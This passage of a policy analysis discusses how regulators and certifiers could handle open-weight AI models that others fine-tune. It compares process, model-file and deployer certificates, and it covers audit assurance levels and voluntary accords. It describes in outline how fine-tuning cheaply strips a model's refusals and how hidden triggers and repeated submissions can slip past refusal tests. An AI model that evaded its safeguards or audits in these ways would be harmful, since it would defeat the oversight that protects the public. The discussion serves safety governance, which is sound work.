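Williams and colleagues consider placing the duty on downstream developers, on the original developers, or on neither and relying instead on liability law and voluntary guidance.

Regulating downstream developers lets an authority act directly against a dangerous modification, but it requires a much larger system covering everyone from individuals to multinational companies. Small firms would find compliance hardest, and some might leave the market or ignore the rules. The authority would need more staff to find violators, and there might not be enough experts to review developers' safety arguments properly.

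Putting the duty upstream keeps the number of regulated companies small. A developer might have to vet customers, watch for attempts to remove safeguards, restrict fine-tuning or leave a safety margin for likely modifications. Chemical suppliers in the EU already have to check that buyers of certain explosives ingredients have a legitimate purpose. But Williams and colleagues concede that many such measures would be impractical for open models. Of those four, only the safety margin would still work after the weights are released. Strict upstream rules could also push developers to forbid useful modifications or keep customers' conversations for long periods. If the rules covered only the original company, it could set up a subsidiary to do the prohibited fine-tuning.

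Liability law does not require a list of dangerous modifications in advance, but it applies only after harm has occurred, and the victim may be unable to show which model was involved or what a developer did wrong. Voluntary guidance is quick to introduce and can be used to test a rule before it becomes compulsory, but the people who cause the most concern are the most likely to ignore it.

The paper recommends starting with guidance and duties for upstream developers, while monitoring whether modified models cause enough harm to justify more. It also sketches a rule for downstream developers that would apply only when they modify an already regulated model. The rule would cover developers who intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards, or who had other reasons to believe the modification could create unacceptable risk. Those reasons could include a warning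 from the original developer, a large gain in ability on tasks from high-risk fields, or heavy use of computing power. These developers would have to register with an authority and show either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that they had taken effective measures against it.

The condition about safeguards would cover the fine-tuning on 500,000 tokens that the one-third test misses by a factor of ten million. Williams and colleagues note that limits based on computation or cost miss small amounts of fine-tuning that remove safeguards. A malicious modifier would not register, but an authority that identified one could penalise the failure to register without first proving that the model had hurt anyone. Hosting sites would also have a clear reason to remove unregistered versions.

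The word "knowingly" makes the rule hard to apply when fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals by accident. A company that retests its fine-tuned model and finds weaker refusals would have knowledge that a company that never tests would lack. To avoid rewarding companies for not testing, the rule would need to come with a duty to run a basic refusal test before supplying a modified model to others. Such a test costs little compared with most commercial fine-tuning projects, but even a small duty would burden hobbyists who share harmless models.

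Williams and colleagues suggest a possible exemption from registration for downstream developers where the original developer has shown that its model cannot pose unacceptable risk even with the safeguards removed. A worst-case evaluation before release could provide that evidence. Thousands of downstream developers would then not have to register, and regulators could concentrate on the models that are dangerous without their safeguards.

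## Certifying the developer's process, the model file or the deployer

An exemption of that kind would depend on a certificate for the model itself. IBM's certificate for Granite covers how the company works, and a hospital or bank that runs a model could seek another for its own system. Fine-tuning by other people affects each of these certificates differently.

### The developer's process

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard behind the Granite certificate, was published in December 2023 and is open to any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI. The organisation must define which of its AI work the management system covers, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and decide how to treat those risks. It must also audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, testing and dealings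 with customers, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

The standard does not set a pass mark for models. Suppose a developer decides that its chat models must refuse 95 percent of a set of harmful requests before release. An auditor would check that someone ran the test, recorded the result and followed the developer's rule for models that fail. A competitor that chose 80 percent could earn the same certificate.

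The EU's Code of Practice deals more directly with the model itself. Providers of models with systemic risk who sign it agree to evaluate each model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report to the AI Office. They must also make their safeguards robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning for the way they plan to release the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that the Code acknowledges the difficulty of monitoring open-weight models after release. The Code therefore encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. But signing the Code is voluntary, and no assessor certifies that providers comply with it.

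The Code's eighth commitment requires signatories to decide who will assure the board that their risk management works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the audits that could provide this assurance, including how quickly they go out of date. Audits of a model's behaviour do so fastest, because new jailbreaks and model designs keep appearing. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging, last longer, and audits of governance, such as who can approve a release, last longest. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a three-year certificate would span about ten releases. Three years may be a sensible term for a finding about how a company approves releases, but it would be far too long for a finding about which requests one model refuses.

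The depth of an audit matters as much as its subject. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far people can rely on an audit of a leading developer:

- AAL-1 takes a few weeks and covers one system. Auditors test it through the company's interface, can turn some filters off, and take most of the company's statements at face value.
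- AAL-2 takes months. Auditors also repeat some of the company's tests, read its safety documents and records of decisions, and interview staff from several departments.
- AAL-3 lasts for years. Auditors have full access to the models' internals, monitor the company continuously and can examine anything that concerns them.
- AAL-4 assumes that the company may be trying to deceive its auditors. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections and use tamper-evident records to check what the company's hardware has been doing.

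In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as immediately achievable and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. According to the paper, the two higher levels might become feasible during 2027 if large investments began soon.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. A correct finding can become misleading within days. One cause is configuration drift, in which a company keeps the same weights but changes the instructions, filters or tools around them. For example, a developer might give a chat model access to email, creating a danger the auditors never tested for.

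The proposal is for closed models, and the paper says only part of it applies to open weights. Auditors could still interview an open-weight developer's staff and inspect its records, and they could examine the published weights without permission. Automatic lapse is harder to apply to open weights because someone must notice the change and tell everyone who relies on the finding, which an open-weight developer usually can't do.

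### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for the most advanced models. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor assesses the controls, and a committee of independent board members oversees the whole process.

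In December the companies agreed that each would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. An auditor could assess "whether the controls work" in three weeks through an interface or in a year inside the company, so outsiders will learn little from the result unless the auditor also states how thorough the audit was.

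Neither Mascellino nor Stan mentions separate treatment of open-weight models, although Meta and OpenAI have both released them. A company can fulfill the duty to monitor a model during deployment for as long as it runs a closed model, but with an open-weight model it can monitor only its own service, not other people's copies.

In August 2026, the White House presented AI companies with another voluntary scheme, which did separate open from closed models. It lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) reported the exemption, and sources told Fortune (2026) that open-weight models appeared to have been left out. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, adds that exempted models might face review later if their capabilities jump.

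Such an exemption is reasonable if open-weight models are well behind closed ones and add little risk. But a review before release matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. If the government waits for a jump in capability, it needs to find out about the jump before the weights are public.

A certificate for a developer's process remains valid however much other people fine-tune the model, because it does not cover the models they produce. A certification standard could still make the certificate more informative about open release by requiring developers to treat publishing weights as a separate decision, test the model without its safeguards before release, and publish a hash for each file and a refusal test that modifiers can repeat. An auditor could check all of these without tracking the model after release.

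### The model file

An artifact certificate can make three different claims about a file, and they need separate wording.

The simplest claim a certificate can make about a model file is that the model refuses harmful requests. For example, it might state that the model declined at least 95 percent of a named set of requests, sent as ordinary prompts with nothing loaded alongside the weights. Fine-tuning creates a different model, to which this result does not apply.

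A second possible claim is that the file resists removal of a safeguard up to a stated budget. The certificate might report that none of the listed attacks restored the model's missing knowledge of hazardous biology for less than $200. This result would still be true if someone later succeeded by spending $300, but it would be misleading if an unlisted attack worked for $20.

The third claim is that the model file is tolerable even with its safeguards removed, because its dangerous abilities stayed within stated limits in a worst-case evaluation. This claim covers other people's fine-tuned versions as long as none is more dangerous than the one the testers built.

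A model can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. A small model that never refuses anything may be tolerable even after any safeguards are removed, because it knows so little. A much more capable model may refuse every harmful request in the test and still be too dangerous to release. If a certificate just used the word "safe", readers couldn't tell which claim the assessor had tested.

Open weights make the refusal claim unusually easy to check. Any competent laboratory can download the file and repeat the test, whereas testers of a closed model depend on the company for access. Checking the other two claims takes more skill and computing power, and sometimes hazardous training data, so the public would have to trust a few specialists.

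Certifiers usually assess complete systems instead of single components. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, found this when they attempted a trial certification of EmoPy, open-source software that recognises emotions in faces. They used an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which requires the AI component to be part of a larger system, so they assessed EmoPy together with a project that used it. The open code allowed a detailed examination, but EmoPy no longer had an active development team, so the researchers had to rely on existing documents and some answers from its former developers. They also found the catalogue cumbersome and slow to use.

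An abandoned language model would present the same problem. A certifier could measure its refusals but might never learn what data it was trained on, and nobody would be responsible for fixing faults.

### The organisation that runs the model

A deployer certificate covers the system people actually use. To stay accurate when the deployer fine-tunes the model, it could work like this:

1. The deployer lists everything that affects the system's answers: the hashes of the weights and any adapter, the standing instructions, the filters, the tools the model can use and the monitoring settings.
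2. The assessor tests the system with those settings and certifies the list together with the results.
3. When the deployer changes anything on the list, the certificate doesn't cover the new version until the deployer has repeated the relevant tests.
4. If the new version passes, the deployer adds it to the list. If it fails, the old version stays in service.
5. The assessor returns from time to time, sometimes without warning, to compare the running system with the list.

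This procedure would detect an accidental loss of refusals before customers encountered it. It would also detect the configuration drift that concerns Brundage and colleagues, because a new filter or tool triggers a test even if the weights have not changed.

Existing schemes provide parts of this procedure. A hospital can already seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification as a user of AI. If it wrote "retest after every fine-tune" into its management system, the auditor would check whether staff followed the rule, but the hospital would have to choose the test and the pass mark itself. According to Gomez and colleagues, AI developers also obtain security certifications such as SOC 2, but these support particular technical claims and do not cover the company's whole system of safety controls.

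Some schemes are closer to product certification. Autischer and colleagues describe one developed by the certification company TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz. The scheme began with low-risk machine-learning applications, and its full list of requirements is not public. Brundage and colleagues mention an underwriting standard proposed by the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), under which insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. The EU's AI Act will require a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, once its rules for such systems apply. It makes an exception for planned changes to systems that continue to learn in use.

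Companies that let customers fine-tune models on their servers are especially well placed for deployer certification, because they hold every custom version and can test it before anyone uses it. If the test has 500 harmful requests and each answer is 200 tokens long, generating the answers would cost 10 cents at $1 per million tokens. Grading would add to that, but the whole test would still be cheap compared with most commercial projects.

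Some unsafe versions would pass the test. If the model must refuse 475 of the 500 requests, a version whose true refusal rate is 93 percent has about a 4 percent chance of passing. A customer who submits 20 slightly different versions would probably have at least one pass, so the company should count failed attempts and test repeat submissions more thoroughly. It also needs filters and monitoring, since a refusal test can miss a hidden trigger like the secret phrase in the experiment by Qi and colleagues.

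Brundage and colleagues do not count hosting customers' fine-tuning as development, so their assurance levels cover a host only if it also develops frontier models. Even an audit of a company that does both could miss the custom versions. Brundage and colleagues call this error portfolio blindness, meaning that auditors examine the best-known system and overlook riskier ones, such as models fine-tuned for particular customers. A deployer certificate should state whether it covers every version the company serves or only the standard one.

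### The certificates compared

The table divides the artifact certificate into its three claims because fine-tuning affects them differently.

| Certificate | What it claims | Who can check it | After fine-tuning by others | Whom it mainly protects | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The developer follows stated procedures | An auditor with inside access | Still true, but silent about the new model | Buyers choosing a developer | Readers take it as a test of the model |
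| Artifact: refuses | This file declined a stated share of test requests | Anyone who can run the file | Does not cover the new model | People who use the exact file | Someone displays it beside a modified copy |
| Artifact: resists removal | Listed attacks failed within a stated budget | Specialists with suitable data | Still true of the original file | Businesses that adapt the model, and to a lesser extent the public | A cheaper attack appears, or readers take "resists" as "prevents" |
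| Artifact: tolerable when stripped | The most dangerous version testers could build stayed within limits | Specialists with suitable data | Covers new versions until someone builds a more dangerous one | The public | Attackers surpass the testers, or the limits were too generous |
| Deployer | The running system passed its tests and gets new ones after changes | An assessor with access to the system | Unaffected by other people's versions; the deployer's own need a retest | Customers and people affected by that system | Readers extend it to other companies that use the same model |

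The last artifact claim is the only one that both concerns the danger to outsiders and still holds after malicious fine-tuning. It is also the hardest to establish, and a very capable model may not meet it. The deployer certificate is the most informative about what an ordinary customer will experience, but it covers one organisation at a time.

### One model in four hands

Suppose the developer of an open-weight model holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and an assessor has also certified the model file. The model refused 98 percent of the test requests, attacks costing up to $200 did not restore its missing knowledge of hazardous biology, and its dangerous abilities stayed within the limits after testers removed its safeguards.

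If a hospital fine-tunes the model on its own records to summarise patients' notes, the refusal result no longer applies. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, training on medical exam questions seldom weakened refusals, but hospital records are different data, so the hospital has to test the new model. The resistance rating is still somewhat reassuring, since ordinary patient notes are unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident. A deployer certificate would be the most useful here because it can cover what matters most to patients, such as whether the summaries are accurate and whether the model reveals details from other people's records, neither of which the developer's assessor tested.

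A start-up uses the model unchanged to answer customers' questions. The hash of its copy matches the one on the certificate, so the refusal result applies to the file, but it may not apply to the start-up's product. Brundage and colleagues warn that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat can still contribute to harm when software connects it to other tools. If the start-up lets the model issue refunds, it needs to test that arrangement too. The developer's process certificate suggests that someone will investigate reported faults, but the start-up has to install any corrected version itself.

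When a hosting platform lets customers fine-tune the model and serves the results, the file's certificate describes only the original model. With a deployer certificate, the platform can truthfully tell the public that every version it serves has passed the refusal test and runs behind the platform's filters. The deployer certificate stops being useful once a customer downloads a custom version and runs it elsewhere. A platform that only stores models for download can check hashes and remove certificates displayed beside the wrong files, but it would have to test an uploaded model to learn whether it refuses anything.

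A malicious downloader removes the model's refusals in a few minutes. The developer still follows good procedures and the original file still refuses, but neither fact protects this person's victims. There is no deployer certificate because nobody applied for one. The resistance rating estimates the cost of restoring the missing biology knowledge, and an estimate of $200 will not reassure a government. The finding that the stripped model stayed within the limits is still true and useful, as long as the downloader has not trained the model better than the testers did. But those limits concern severe dangers, and a model within them could still write convincing fraudulent emails.

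### Whether certification suits open weights

Some critics would say that certifying an open-weight model does more harm than good because people will trust it too much. The misreported Granite certificate and the licence terms that disappear when people republish models both support this worry. Brundage and colleagues point out that even a correct finding about one system can mislead people who take it as evidence about the whole company.

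Precise wording and automatic lapse would help people who look up the certificate but would do little for someone who sees a copied badge on a download page. A certifier should therefore be reluctant to issue a badge for refusals alone, and could publish the result as a test report instead. This objection to badges is much weaker for deployers, because an identifiable company displays the certificate and loses it if it fails a retest. Withholding certificates also has drawbacks. Özcan and colleagues note that outsiders currently cannot verify whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. In their example, Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own framework.

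Open-weight developers might object that certification will favour closed vendors. A closed vendor can obtain one certificate for its running service and offer every customer the same assurance, which an open-weight developer can't do for services it doesn't run. Brundage and colleagues expect audited developers to gain an advantage in procurement, especially with governments and regulated industries. If auditors design the highest assurance levels around closed models, open-weight developers may be unable to reach them however careful they are.

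In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter in defence of open weights (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that OpenAI added its name later, and that the letter warned of "premature restrictions". A compulsory certificate that only closed vendors could obtain would restrict open models in practice, although the letter was not about certification.

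A bank that runs an open-weight model can earn a deployer certificate itself, and in one respect this is easier than it is for a bank that rents a closed model. The open-weight model file changes only when the bank changes it, whereas a closed vendor may update its model or filters while the bank's certificate is in force. Open-weight models are still at a disadvantage in certification, which partly reflects a real difference in risk, since a closed vendor can correct or withdraw its model. Rules become unfair if they require open-weight developers to show continuous monitoring and do not accept a strong worst-case test instead.

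*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open weights would not solve the problem, because fine-tuning also removes the safeguards of closed models. Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI never released. Gomes adds that restrictions could push users towards unsupervised channels and deepen poorer countries' dependence on foreign companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the specialised processors that AI needs.

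The argument is right that refusal training is weak, but it omits the checks a hosting company can make. A company that hosts fine-tuning can inspect the training data, retest the fine-tuned model and delete it, none of which is possible with a downloaded copy. The successful attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo is a reason to require those checks of hosting companies, but it doesn't show that hosted and downloaded models are equally hard to control.

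The evidence that restrictions push activity out of sight is also indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not what would happen if developers published fewer weights. The concern also doesn't apply to a voluntary certificate, because it restricts nobody.

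Gomes proposes hardware controls, such as chips that record training runs and can prove what they have run. If such chips were common, an assessor could check remotely whether a deployer had fine-tuned its model since the last test. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware would still run downloaded models without recording anything. Gomes also points to product liability for companies that deploy modified models. Liability would give these companies a reason to seek deployer certificates without limiting the publication of weights.

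The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, proposes tiers of release instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed models. Developers would open a model further only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists possible intermediate forms, including access for vetted researchers and downloads for approved users.

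Limiting downloads to approved users would solve some practical problems of certifying a file. The developer would know who had a copy, could warn them if the assessor withdrew the certificate, and could make retesting after fine-tuning a condition of access. But one recipient can leak the weights, and contracts do not bind people who obtain a leaked copy. Özcan and colleagues themselves note that Meta's licence reportedly failed to prevent Chinese military use of its models. Requiring approval also excludes some of the people who benefit most from open weights, such as independent researchers and small firms without the right connections.

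Tiers would still need certificates, because someone has to decide when a model can move from one tier to the next. The worst-case claim about the file is the natural evidence for the final step to open release. Companies would also have to accept the same evidence. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, so a careful developer's restraint protects the public only until a less careful one catches up.
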